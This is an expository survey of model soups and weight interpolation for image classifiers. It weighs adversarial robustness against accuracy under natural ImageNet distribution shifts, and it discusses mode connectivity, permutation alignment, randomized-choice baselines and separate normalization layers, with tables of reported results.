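# Weight interpolation and model soups between adversarial robustness and robustness to natural shifts

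## What is averaged and what is traded

Weight interpolation makes a new neural network out of two or more trained ones by averaging their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The result, usually called a model soup, is the same size as a single network and takes the same computation to run. In image classification, researchers have used soups to combine a network that resists deliberate tampering with one that is more accurate on ordinary pictures. Training a network to resist tampering usually lowers its accuracy on untouched images, and has a mixed effect on its accuracy on images that are merely unusual, such as sketches or blurred photographs. If the two networks were trained from the same checkpoint, their weights can be averaged in any proportion, and each proportion gives a different classifier without further training.

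### Attacks, and training against them

An image classifier is a function f(θ, x), where θ is all the network's weights and x is an image, represented as a list of d colour values between 0 and 1. It returns one score for each of K classes and predicts the class with the highest score. Nominal training is ordinary training on unperturbed images, which adjusts θ to lower a loss L that is small when the correct class y gets a high score. The standard large benchmark is ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Clean accuracy is the share of its unperturbed test images that a network classifies correctly.

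An attacker adds a small perturbation δ to the image in order to change the prediction. The threat model is the set of perturbations the attacker may use. Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues (2023), in *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts*, write it as

Δ(x) = { δ : ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε and x + δ stays within [0, 1]ᵈ }.

The budget ε limits the size of the perturbation δ, and p determines which norm measures that size. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single colour value, the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. The most common setting on ImageNet is ℓ∞ with ε = 4/255. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so an attacker can change every value by up to four steps, which is hard to see.

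Nobody can search Δ(x) exhaustively. The standard attack, projected gradient descent, computes the direction in which the loss rises fastest as the image changes, takes a step that way, moves the result back into Δ(x) if it has left it, and repeats. Adversarial training runs a short version of this attack at every training step:

min over θ of Σ₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ ∈ Δ(x) of L(f(θ, x + δ), y) ].

The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the trainer solves the outer minimization. If Δ(x) contains only the zero perturbation, the formula reduces to nominal training.

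Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried. It is an upper estimate, since a better attack can only lower it. For example, in *Revisiting Adapters with Adversarial Training*, Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022) adversarially trained a ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with 86 million weights, on ImageNet at ε = 4/255. Its robust accuracy was 56.19% against 40 steps of projected gradient descent and 54.15% against a stronger mixture of attacks.

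They also trained the same architecture nominally. That model has 82.64% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, meaning the attacker succeeded on practically every image. The adversarially trained model has 76.88% clean accuracy and 56.19% robust accuracy, so adversarial training lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 5.76 points.

### Natural shifts are several quantities

A natural shift is a change in the test images that no attacker chose. Researchers usually measure it with a family of test sets derived from ImageNet:

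- ReaL, from *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), keeps the original validation images and reassesses their labels. It is hardly a shift at all, but papers list it with the others.
- V2, from *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), consists of new photographs whose collectors followed the original procedure closely.
- ImageNet-A, from *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), holds 7,500 real photographs. Its makers deleted every candidate that a ResNet-50, a standard older network, got right.
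- ImageNet-R, from *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), holds 30,000 artistic renditions, such as paintings and cartoons, of 200 of the classes.
- ImageNet-Sketch, by Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, holds sketch-like images for the same classes as the original test.
- ImageNet-C, by Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applies 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital damage to the original images, each at five severities.
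- Conflict Stimuli, by Geirhos and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, puts the texture of one class on the shape of another, for example elephant skin on a cat. The shape counts as the right answer.

Papers differ on whether corruptions count as natural shifts. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) reserves "natural" for unmodified images and calls computed corruptions synthetic. It also reports that robustness to synthetic shifts is at best a weak predictor of robustness to natural ones, which is a reason not to expect a single number to summarize robustness across all of these test sets.

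The two networks that Rebuffi and colleagues trained bear this out:

| Test set | Nominal | Adversarial | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (clean) | 82.64% | 76.88% | −5.76 |
| ReaL | 87.33% | 83.91% | −3.42 |
| V2 | 71.42% | 64.81% | −6.61 |
| ImageNet-A | 28.03% | 12.35% | −15.68 |
| ImageNet-C | 64.45% | 55.44% | −9.01 |
| ImageNet-R | 47.94% | 55.76% | +7.82 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 34.43% | 40.11% | +5.68 |
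| Conflict Stimuli | 30.47% | 59.45% | +28.98 |
| Mean | 55.84% | 56.09% | +0.25 |

The two networks are not equivalent, but their means in the bottom row, which papers in this field often use to rank methods, are nearly the same. This near-tie depends on one test set, Conflict Stimuli, which has only 1,280 images. Without it, the nominal model leads by 3.9 points.

Accuracy on V2 falls by roughly as much as the drop on the original test set would predict, since a point on the original test generally corresponds to slightly more than a point on V2. The drops on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-C are larger than that. The gains are all on datasets that preserve an object's outline but not its usual surface. The common explanation is that adversarial training makes a network rely less on texture and more on shape.

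The 29-point gain on Conflict Stimuli is weak evidence about which features the adversarially trained network uses. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the "texture" in the conflict images also carries colour and pieces of contour, and that it fills the background as well as the object, which biases the test towards texture answers. They instead removed one kind of information at a time, and a conventionally trained ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture and 28% when they scrambled local shape.

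The labels are another source of doubt. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, re-annotated the whole ImageNet validation set. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, that 33.3% of the images showed objects of more than one class, and that these problems carry over into the derived test sets. The problems probably don't undermine differences of 6 or 16 points, but the differences of a few tenths of a point that separate many soups from their rivals are much less trustworthy.

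Another possible explanation for the loss on ImageNet-C is that the attack budget was chosen with attackers in mind. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) tested this in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* by varying the budget, ε. On CIFAR-10-C, a corrupted version of a dataset of small images, nominal training reached 74.5% accuracy, adversarial training at the usual ε = 8/255 reached 73.8%, and adversarial training at ε = 1/255 reached 82.7%. They argue that a larger budget lowers clean accuracy, and that past some point this loss lowers accuracy on corrupted images too. On corrupted images from a 100-class subset of ImageNet, adversarial training had almost no benefit, with 47.5% for nominal training, 47.7% for the best ℓ∞ budget and 48.4% for the best ℓ2 budget.

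So the best amount of adversarial training depends on the shift, and Kireev and colleagues had to train a new network for every value of ε they tried. They used the 100-class subset because the same search on full ImageNet would have taken too much compute. Much of the appeal of soups is that they allow a similar adjustment after training.

### The soup formula and its first uses

Given n networks of identical architecture with weights θ₁, …, θₙ, a soup is the network with weights

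θ(w) = w₁θ₁ + … + wₙθₙ, where w₁ + … + wₙ = 1.

The wᵢ are the mixing weights. The soup is an interpolation if they all lie between 0 and 1, and an extrapolation otherwise. For two networks, a single weight w is enough: θ(w) = (1 − w)θ₀ + wθ₁.

Averaging weights differs from averaging outputs. An ensemble runs every network on the image and averages their scores, which takes one forward pass per network, whereas a soup averages the weights into a single network and needs only one pass. The two methods give the same scores when the networks differ only in their final linear layer, because each network then multiplies the same features by its own matrix, and multiplying by the average of two matrices gives the average of the two products. When the networks differ in earlier layers, the scores depend non-linearly on the weights, so averaging two good networks is not guaranteed to produce a good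 one.

The first prominent uses concerned natural shifts alone, with no attacker. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) started from CLIP, a network trained on images and captions from the web. CLIP can classify images "zero-shot", without training on ImageNet, by comparing them with captions such as "a photo of a lemon". Fine-tuning it on ImageNet raised accuracy there from 76.6% to 86.2% but lowered average accuracy over five natural shifts from 73.4% to 68.6%. The five were V2, R, Sketch, A and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in varied scenes. Averaging the zero-shot and fine-tuned weights equally, a method the paper named WiSE-FT, gave 86.8% on ImageNet and 76.9% on the shifts, both higher than either network achieved alone.

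Their partial explanation is that the parent models make different mistakes and that each is more confident where it is more accurate. They studied this mostly in the simple case where only the final layer changes, and left the shape of the loss surface between fully fine-tuned networks as an open problem.

A year later Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, applied the idea to the leftovers of an ordinary hyperparameter search. They fine-tuned 72 copies of a smaller CLIP model with different learning rates, augmentations and so on. A "greedy" recipe sorted the copies by accuracy on held-out data and added each to the average only if held-out accuracy did not fall. It kept five of them. Here is how that soup compares with the alternatives on ImageNet and on the average of the same five shifts:

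| CLIP ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | Five shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 80.38% | 47.83% |
| Soup of all 72 | 79.97% | 51.45% |
| Greedy soup | 81.03% | 50.75% |
| Ensemble of all 72 | 81.19% | 50.77% |
| Greedy ensemble | 81.90% | 49.44% |

With a much larger network, ViT-G, the greedy soup averaged the weights of 14 of 58 fine-tuned models. It reached 90.94% on ImageNet, a record at the time, and 85.02% on the shifts. The model with the best held-out accuracy reached 90.72% and 84.38%.

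*Model soups* also contains an approximation for when averaging weights should do as well as averaging outputs. For two networks, with L the average loss at mixing weight w,

L(soup) − L(ensemble) ≈ ½ w(1 − w) · [ −L″(soup) + β² · V ].

L″(soup) is the curvature of the soup's loss along the path between the two networks. If the loss is bowl-shaped along the path, the curvature is positive and the term favours the soup. V measures how unevenly the two networks' scores differ from class to class, weighted by the probabilities the soup assigns, and β is a scaling constant. V is never negative, so it always favours the ensemble, and it is small when the networks are similar or the soup is confident. The approximation holds only where the scores change almost linearly along the path. A nominal and an adversarially trained network should have quite different scores on attacked images, so V should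 matter more for them than for 72 variants of the same recipe.

*Model soups need only one ingredient* (2026) describes how to re-weight a single fine-tuned checkpoint. Using the re-weighted checkpoint as the fine-tuned end of WiSE-FT gave better combinations of scores on all five natural shifts. *Self-Soupervision* (2026) reports soups that beat an ensemble by 0.9 points on ImageNet-C and by 2.1 on LAION-C, another robustness test set.

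### The straight line, and a coin that reaches it

With two scores that conflict, one wants the frontier: the set of attainable pairs in which neither score can rise without the other falling. Plotting a family of soups by clean and robust accuracy gives a curve, and it is tempting to admire the curve for being smooth. The comparison that matters is with the straight-line baseline, the scores one gets by averaging the two parents' scores in the same proportion as their weights:

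A(w) = (1 − w)A₀ + wA₁.

The two models that WiSE-FT interpolates have a mean accuracy of 81.4% on ImageNet and 71.0% on the natural shifts. Their soup scores 5.4 and 5.9 points higher.

Wortsman and colleagues noted in the WiSE-FT paper that the line A(w) can always be achieved without averaging weights. If each image is given to network 1 with probability w and to network 0 otherwise, the expected accuracy on a fixed set of images is exactly A(w). Their setting had no attacker, but a short extension of the argument covers one.

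Take a test image x, and let cᵢ(δ) equal 1 if network i classifies x + δ correctly and 0 if it does not. Suppose the attacker has full knowledge of both networks and of w, but must choose δ before the draw. The chance of a correct answer is then (1 − w)c₀(δ) + wc₁(δ), and the attacker picks the δ that makes this smallest. Whatever the choice, c₀(δ) is at least its own minimum and c₁(δ) is at least its own minimum. Hence

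min over δ of [ (1 − w)c₀(δ) + wc₁(δ) ] ≥ (1 − w) · min c₀(δ) + w · min c₁(δ).

Averaged over the test images, the left side is the expected robust accuracy of the random choice and the right side is the straight line. For clean accuracy, δ is zero, so the two sides are equal. A weighted random choice between any two networks therefore reaches at least the baseline on both scores at once, even if the networks have no common origin.

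The draw must be independent of the image and beyond the attacker's control, a condition that *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) states explicitly. Secrecy matters less, because an attacker who learns the outcome of the draw before choosing δ can lower the expected score to the line but no further. The guarantee covers only the expected score on a single attempt, since an attacker who can submit the same image many times will eventually draw the weaker network.

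Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, proved more generally that the error rate under attack is a convex function of the probabilities of choosing each classifier, for any collection of classifiers and any closed and bounded set of perturbations. For two networks, choosing one at random with probabilities w and 1 − w gives an error rate under attack that is lower than the weighted average of the networks' own rates by exactly P · min(w, 1 − w). Here P is the share of images on which the attacker can fool either network but cannot fool both with the same perturbation. They expect P to be modest in practice, because perturbations that fool one network tend to fool others.

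Choosing between the two ViT-B/16 networks above with a fair coin gives 79.76% clean accuracy. If the measured robust accuracies are exact, the expected robust accuracy is at least 28.1%, and it cannot exceed 50% because the attacker can always defeat the nominal network. Along the line, robust accuracy rises by about 9.8 points for each point of clean accuracy lost. A soup of comparable parents that lost two points of clean accuracy would therefore need more than 19.5% robust accuracy to do better than the line.

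This rate of exchange is what matters, so a soup need not beat the baseline on both scores at the same w. A soup at w = 0.5 might have lower clean accuracy than the baseline and still lie above the line joining its parents on the plot, if its gain in robust accuracy more than makes up for the loss.

A soup that lies exactly on the line is still more practical than the coin. It requires storing one network instead of two, and it gives the same answer every time, which removes the problem of repeated attempts. To offer more than convenience, it must lie above the line, and by a clear margin if P is not negligible. A smooth transition between the two networks is little evidence of a benefit by itself, because the coin also provides one, whatever the theorems on the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy imply.

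## Separately trained networks, where averaging fails

If two networks have no common origin, averaging their weights usually gives a network worse than either, and often a useless one. Rebuffi and colleagues tried it with a nominal and an adversarially trained ViT-B/16, each trained separately from scratch for 300 epochs. They averaged the weights in steps of a tenth. Here are some of the soups next to the straight-line baseline for the same proportions:

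| Share of nominal weights | Clean, soup | Clean, baseline | Robust, soup | Robust, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.88% | 76.88% | 56.19% | 56.19% |
| 10% | 28.72% | 77.46% | 8.56% | 50.57% |
| 20% | 1.38% | 78.03% | 0.06% | 44.95% |
| 50% | 0.14% | 79.76% | 0.01% | 28.10% |
| 80% | 43.25% | 81.49% | 0.14% | 11.24% |
| 90% | 78.56% | 82.06% | 0.01% | 5.62% |
| 100% | 82.64% | 82.64% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

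The half-and-half soup performs at about chance, which is 0.1% for 1,000 classes. Mixing 10% of the nominal weights into the adversarially trained network lowers its clean accuracy by 48 points and removes most of its robustness. Mixing 10% of the adversarially trained weights into the nominal network lowers its clean accuracy by only 4 points but adds no robustness. Every soup in the table scores far below what we would get by choosing one of the two networks at random for each input, with probabilities equal to the mixing weights.

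The outputs of two separately trained networks combine well, so the damage comes from averaging their weights. An ensemble of a nominal and an adversarially trained network reached 82.86% clean accuracy, slightly more than either network alone.

### Why the average collapses

A very small network is enough to show how this can happen. It has one input, two hidden units and one output:

f(x) = b₁·relu(a₁x) + b₂·relu(a₂x),

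where relu(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. With a = (1, −1) and b = (1, −1), this is relu(x) − relu(−x), which equals x for every input. Now swap the two hidden units, so that a = (−1, 1) and b = (−1, 1). The same two terms appear in the opposite order, and the network still returns x. But the average of the two sets of weights is zero everywhere, so the averaged network returns 0 whatever the input.

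At other mixing weights the collapse is partial. The weights in each layer are multiplied by 1 − 2w, so the output is (1 − 2w)²x, or 0.64x at w = 0.1. In a chain of ten such networks, each with its units swapped, the factor of 0.64 applies ten times and leaves about 1% of the signal. Real networks have normalization layers and shortcut connections that limit this shrinkage, so the chain only illustrates how mixing in a little of another network can do great damage in a deep network.

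The same freedom exists in any layer of interchangeable units. For a network with weight matrices W₁ and W₂ and a nonlinearity η that acts on each unit separately, reordering the hidden units with a permutation matrix P changes nothing, provided the next layer undoes the reordering:

W₂Pᵀ η(P W₁x) = W₂ η(W₁x).

A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 possible orderings. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Structural Symmetries* why separate training runs end up with different orderings. The usual random initializations and gradient descent both treat all the units of a layer alike, so which unit learns which feature depends on chance. The channels of a convolutional network and the attention heads of a transformer are interchangeable in the same way.

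Averaging also reduces the variance of the weights. If two networks have independent weights with mean zero and equal variance, the variance of their average is (1 − w)² + w² times the original, or half of it at the midpoint. In *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026) move one trained network step by step towards another and correct for this by rescaling each layer to its original variance. Rescaling does not guarantee a low loss, so they also retrain the network after every step.

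It is less clear how much the order of the units contributed to the failure of the ViT-B/16 soup. The two networks also had different training objectives, and Rebuffi and colleagues averaged them without aligning their units first. To fix the problem, they trained one network that shares all its weights between the two objectives except for a single token. They suspected that this sharing makes soups possible, but said they had no theory to support the idea.

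### Loss barriers and two ways to remove them

The usual measure of such a failure is the loss barrier. Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, define it for two networks with roughly equal loss as

B = max over w in [0, 1] of L(θ(w)) − ½[L(θ₀) + L(θ₁)].

Two networks are linearly mode-connected if B is close to zero on the straight line between them. A "mode" here is a trained network with low loss. The condition of equal loss matters here because a nominal and an adversarially trained network have very different losses on attacked images. If those losses were 10 and 2, a path on which the loss fell steadily from one to the other would still have a barrier of 4 by this formula. It is fairer to compare the path's loss with the weighted average (1 − w)L(θ₀) + wL(θ₁), which is the loss version of the straight-line baseline.

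According to Yao and colleagues, linear connectivity commonly appears when networks share an early part of their training or when their units have been aligned by permutation.

Starting from the same random initialization is sometimes enough to keep the barrier between two networks low. Altıntaş, Bachmann and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Linear Mode Connectivity*, trained pairs of small networks from the same initialization, with different data orderings and augmentations. They measured the barrier in points of test error and counted a pair as connected if it was below about 2 points. For a network with one hidden layer on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the barrier was 0.05 points with plain stochastic gradient descent at a high learning rate. With Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, it was 2.86 points at a high learning rate, and 0.23 when the rate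 rose gradually over the first 5% of training. Depth made Adam's effect much worse. In a purely linear network of eight layers, the barrier was 0.06 points with gradient descent and 73.78 with Adam, both at a medium learning rate.

Harder datasets also raised the barrier, as did layers that reuse the same weights in several places, such as convolutions and attention. The experiments are small, and the attention-based network became connected again at a low enough learning rate, but they suggest that a large transformer trained on ImageNet with a variant of Adam, like the one Rebuffi and colleagues used, is an unfavourable case for averaging. According to Altıntaş and colleagues, earlier work connected more complex vision networks by training one network for a while before splitting it into two runs. Fine-tuned networks already have this advantage because they start from the same trained checkpoint.

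The second way takes networks that are already trained and looks for the permutation of one network's units that best matches the other's, for example by comparing their weights or activations. *Model Merging* (2026) reports barriers on the CIFAR-10 test set before and after matching with Git Re-Basin, a widely used algorithm. The barrier fell from 8.37 to 1.54 for a ResNet of eight times the usual width, and from 7.36 to 0.64 for a VGG16, an older convolutional network.

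Alignment seems to work only when networks are wide enough. Kiss and colleagues trained 100 copies of a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 at each of several widths and aligned them in pairs. At the standard width and at twice that width, the barriers stayed large even after alignment. They note that the original demonstration of Git Re-Basin needed networks 16 to 32 times wider than the baseline, and that the first demonstration for transformers came only in 2025 and required accounting for symmetries beyond permutations.

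Kiss and colleagues found that, in networks 16 times the standard width, a soup with 10% of an aligned partner's weights was on average 0.18 points more accurate than the original network. Without alignment, the same soup was 0.07 points less accurate, and a step of the same length in a random direction barely changed accuracy. The gain is tiny, but it depends on the partner being a trained network whose units are ordered to match the original's.

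Finding the right permutation is a hard search problem. *Git Re-Basin* (2022) gives an example where greedy matching fails. Two small networks both compute f(x) = x, up to a negligible constant, but one passes the signal through the first unit in each hidden layer and the other through the second. Their first-layer weights are identical, so a procedure that matches the first layer before considering later ones leaves the units in their original order. Working through the example shows that averaging the networks then gives about x/2, whereas swapping the units in both hidden layers of one network before averaging gives x.

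Franke, Heinrich and colleagues (2025) merged larger groups of networks this way in *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin*. Performance fell much more than the original paper had reported. The merged networks gained some robustness to adversarial and other perturbations, and the gain grew with the number of networks merged.

Another approach tries to prevent the problem before training by fixing some of a layer's weights at constants that are the same in every run, so that in theory the units are no longer interchangeable. Some schemes of this kind allow separately trained networks to be averaged without alignment, and others do not. Bürgin and colleagues suggest that this is because training tends to favor small weights, so it assigns features to units consistently only if a different assignment would need larger ones. The inputs to a layer usually vary in few directions,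 and a unit that receives no input from one pixel can often infer its value from correlated pixels. Two units with different fixed weights may therefore be able to compute the same feature with weights of nearly the same size, and which unit does so again depends on chance. The approach also cannot help with two networks that have already been trained.

### Curved paths and the barrier under attack

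A straight line is only one way to get from one network to another. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, trained curves between separately trained networks and then attacked the networks along them. Their curve bends towards a third set of weights, θₘ:

φ(t) = (1 − t)²θ₀ + 2t(1 − t)θₘ + t²θ₁.

The end networks stay fixed. Training repeatedly draws a random t between 0 and 1 and adjusts θₘ to lower the loss of the network φ(t) on the training images. This took 100 epochs, so finding a curve takes much more compute than averaging weights into a soup. Curves are more useful for exploring which networks are connected.

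In their main experiment, Zhao and colleagues used three kinds of pairs of VGG networks on CIFAR-10: two nominal networks, one nominal and one adversarially trained, and two adversarially trained. They trained a curve between the networks in each pair on the ordinary loss. They then attacked nine networks along each curve with ten steps of projected gradient descent at ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. They measured the loss on the attacked test images, which they call the robustness loss.

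None of the curves had a barrier on unperturbed images. The robustness loss peaked between the ends in all three cases, and the peak was more pronounced when at least one end was adversarially trained. Even when both ends were robust, the networks along the curve were less so. The pattern was similar on CIFAR-100 for the first two kinds of pair, the only ones tested there. Low-loss curves also connected ordinary networks on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, but the experiments with attacked images did not include it.

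Zhao and colleagues looked for an explanation in the input Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the image. Its largest eigenvalue, λ, measures how sharply the loss curves in the direction where it curves most. Along each path, λ and the robustness loss rose and fell together. To see why they might, let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the image and H the input Hessian, and take a perturbation of length ε in the direction of g. To second order, the attacked loss is

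L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ε‖g‖ + ½ε² · gᵀHg / ‖g‖².

If L(x) and the length of g stay constant along the path, only the last term can change. It equals ½ε²λ if g points in the direction of greatest curvature.

The correlation is more convincing than the proof. To show that the length of the gradient stays constant, Zhao and colleagues assume that each image's loss is constant along the path, and differentiate that equality with respect to the image. This step requires the equality to hold for all nearby images too. If it did, differentiating again would show that the Hessian is also constant, so there would be no hill to explain. They observed only that the average loss is flat, which is a much weaker condition. They also mention that λ tracked the loss on attacked images but not necessarily the error rate.

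A hill in the robustness loss near the nominal end could appear with no change in robust accuracy. A nominal network already misclassifies practically every attacked image, so its robust accuracy can hardly fall further, but its loss on those images can still rise if it becomes more confident in its wrong answers.

Zhao and colleagues took the barrier between nominal and adversarially trained networks as geometric evidence for a "no free lunch" hypothesis, that robustness always comes with some drawback. Whether or not a barrier can prove such a limit, this one depends partly on how they chose the path. They trained it only on unperturbed images, with an objective that doesn't reward robustness, so robustness would be expected to drop between the ends.

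An appendix to the same paper supports this reading for two of the three pairs. It describes training the curve adversarially, by attacking each sampled network φ(t) and adjusting θₘ to lower its loss on the attacked images. The barrier disappeared between two adversarially trained networks and between two nominal ones, and the attack's success rate was flat along both curves. A barrier remained between a nominal and an adversarially trained network, and the paper concludes that such a pair is not connected under either loss.

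That is the paper's best evidence for a real separation between the two kinds of network, and it should be given some weight. But it covers only curves with a single bend, between networks whose units had not been aligned.

In *Optimizing Mode Connectivity via Neuron Alignment* (2020), Tatro, Chen and colleagues tested how alignment affects curves. They ran some training images through both networks, computed how strongly each unit in one correlated with each unit in the same layer of the other, and chose the matching with the highest total correlation. This takes much less compute than training the curve. On CIFAR-100, they got the same matching from 2,500 images as from 10,000. They then trained the curve between the first network and the reordered second one.

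Alignment greatly reduced the robustness barrier between two adversarially trained networks, and the curve then contained networks that were more accurate and more robust. Much of the barrier had therefore come from the order of the units. Tatro and colleagues also proved, for a closely related way of matching, that alignment lowers an upper bound on the average loss along the best curve. Lowering that bound does not guarantee a lower loss, and their evidence is mainly experimental. The robustness result concerns pairs of adversarially trained networks, so it does not show what alignment would do for a nominal network and an adversarially trained one.

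*Bridging Models to Defend* (2023) later used curves between robust networks as a source of candidate networks. It scored robustness by the lowest accuracy across several ℓp attacks.

### When interpolation helps under natural shifts

When networks share a starting point, averaging them usually doesn't fail catastrophically, but it doesn't always improve results either. Most of the evidence comes from CLIP and WiSE-FT, which averages a zero-shot network with its fine-tuned version. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) applied WiSE-FT to CLIP models with different pretraining data. For models trained on data from OpenAI or from LAION, an organization that publishes open image datasets, the averaged network often did better on the ImageNet shifts than both the zero-shot and the fine-tuned network. The paper suggests that the exceptions are due to zero-shot networks that had low accuracy to begin with.

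Barriers seem to matter here too. *Unveiling CLIP Dynamics* (Abdollahpourrostam, Sanyal and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2024) found that interpolation gained more accuracy under shift when there was no barrier on the line between the zero-shot and fine-tuned networks. Fine-tuning with a small learning rate and without data augmentation gave lower error under shift. A small learning rate presumably keeps the fine-tuned network close to its starting point, but the result is a correlation and does not establish that this closeness caused the lower error.

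A popular hypothesis is that averaging works in flat regions, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. Abdollahpoorrostam (2024), in *In Search of the Successful Interpolation*, tested it on nine CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet, with ImageNet-A as the shift. Some gained a good deal from interpolation. Others were failures, meaning that no soup on the line did better than the zero-shot network. The paper measures sharpness as the average rise in loss when one adds random noise to the weights, in proportion to their size:

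S = average of L(θ + δ) − L(θ), where each δᵢ is normal with standard deviation ρ|θᵢ|.

With the noise scaled this way, rescaling the weights alone does not change the result. Sharpness did not predict which soups would do well, and flatter networks consistently did worse on ImageNet-A.

Abdollahpoorrostam then looked at single layers. A "straggler" is a layer that creates a barrier when it alone moves from its zero-shot to its fine-tuned weights. In the failed cases, at least one layer had a sharpness close to zero, which the paper proposes as a warning sign. But the successful models also had such a layer at the mixing weight where their accuracy peaked, so the sign is of limited use unless one also knows where along the interpolation it appears. Measuring sharpness also requires labelled images from the shift, and anyone who has those can test the soups directly. In two failed models,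 zeroing a random half of the straggler layers' weights before interpolating prevented the collapse, which suggests that a few layers can make an otherwise good average fail.

More recent work on curves is kinder to flatness. Calatrava, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *SAM-on-the-Curve*, connected separately trained networks with a curve that has two adjustable control points. At each sampled point on it they lowered the worst loss within a small distance ρ in weight space:

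minimize ∫₀¹ max over ‖e‖ ≤ ρ of L(φ(t) + e) dt.

The perturbation e applies to the weights, so this is not adversarial training in the sense used so far. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the variance of the loss along the curve fell from 0.056 to 0.0021. Under severe blur from CIFAR-10-C, the network at the midpoint was up to 6.09 points more accurate than the one at the midpoint of an ordinary curve. Some barriers were negative, meaning that networks partway along the curve had a lower loss than the average of its two ends.

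The 6.09-point gain is the best case, and it is measured against the midpoint of another curve, not against the original networks. It need not contradict the CLIP result, because Calatrava and colleagues trained small networks to be flat along a whole path, whereas Abdollahpoorrostam compared finished networks that happened to differ in sharpness. For someone who has two fine-tuned checkpoints and does not want to train a curve, the checkpoints' sharpness is a poor guide to whether averaging them will help. Evaluating a few mixing weights on held-out shifted images is more reliable.

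## One network with two classification tokens

To make averaging work, Rebuffi and colleagues trained a single vision transformer with two modes, one for clean images and one for attacked images. The modes differ in only 768 of about 86 million parameters, and averaging those parameters gives a range of classifiers between the two modes. The design builds on earlier work on training with clean and attacked images together.

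### Separate normalization layers

Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, wanted to use attacked images to raise clean accuracy, not to build a defence. Simply mixing attacked images into the training data often lowered accuracy instead. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it fell by 3.2 points, from 76.7%.

They blamed batch normalization. A layer of this kind takes a feature x, subtracts its mean μ over the current batch of images, divides by the standard deviation σ, and then applies a learned scale γ and offset b:

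γ · (x − μ)/σ + b.

At test time, the layer uses running averages of μ and σ from training. If clean and attacked images produce features with different distributions, a mean and standard deviation computed over both will match neither distribution.

Their method, AdvProp, therefore gives the network two sets of normalization layers, one for clean images and one for attacked images, and shares everything else. After training, AdvProp drops the layers for attacked images. With this change, the ResNet-50 gained 0.4 points instead of losing 3.2. For EfficientNet-B7, a large convolutional network, AdvProp raised accuracy from 84.5% to 85.2% on ImageNet and from 37.7% to 44.7% on ImageNet-A, and it reduced errors on ImageNet-C.

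Separate layers mattered less for larger networks, at least on ordinary images. An EfficientNet-B7 trained on the same mixture with a single set of layers reached 85.1% on these images, almost as high as with two sets, but it was still 4.3 points behind on ImageNet-A.

Xie and Yuille (2019) made the same argument about robustness in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*. Adding clean images to adversarial training greatly reduced robust accuracy, and using separate normalization layers for clean and adversarial images restored it. They concluded that the mixed statistics had caused the drop.

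### Separate parameters matter more than separate statistics

Two sets of normalization layers differ in their statistics, μ and σ, and in their learned scales and offsets, γ and b. Rebuffi and colleagues tested the effect of each on a ResNet-50. When clean and attacked images shared both, robust accuracy fell to almost zero by the end of training. When they shared only the statistics, robust accuracy matched that of fully separate layers, which was above 34%.

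They also tried layer normalization and group normalization, which process each image separately and so have no batch statistics to mix. Networks with a single set of these layers lost their robustness too, and separate scales and offsets again prevented the loss. Xie and Yuille had reported that group normalization was enough. Rebuffi and colleagues attribute the difference to the earlier paper's weaker attack, which pushed each image towards one particular wrong class and so did not reveal the failure.

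Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, repeated the test on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and added the missing case, separate statistics with shared parameters. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. Here are the results, using the layers for attacked images wherever there are two sets:

| Statistics | Scale and offset | Clean, ε = 8/255 | Robust, ε = 8/255 | Clean, ε = 16/255 | Robust, ε = 16/255 |
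|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Shared | 88.06% | 7.03% | 93.70% | 0.48% |
| Separate | Separate | 82.77% | 46.19% | 61.84% | 23.14% |
| Shared | Separate | 81.86% | 44.63% | 60.02% | 23.43% |
| Separate | Shared | 85.49% | 42.96% | 55.91% | 10.64% |

Separate parameters are enough at both budgets. Separate statistics produce most of the effect at the smaller budget but much less of it at the larger one.

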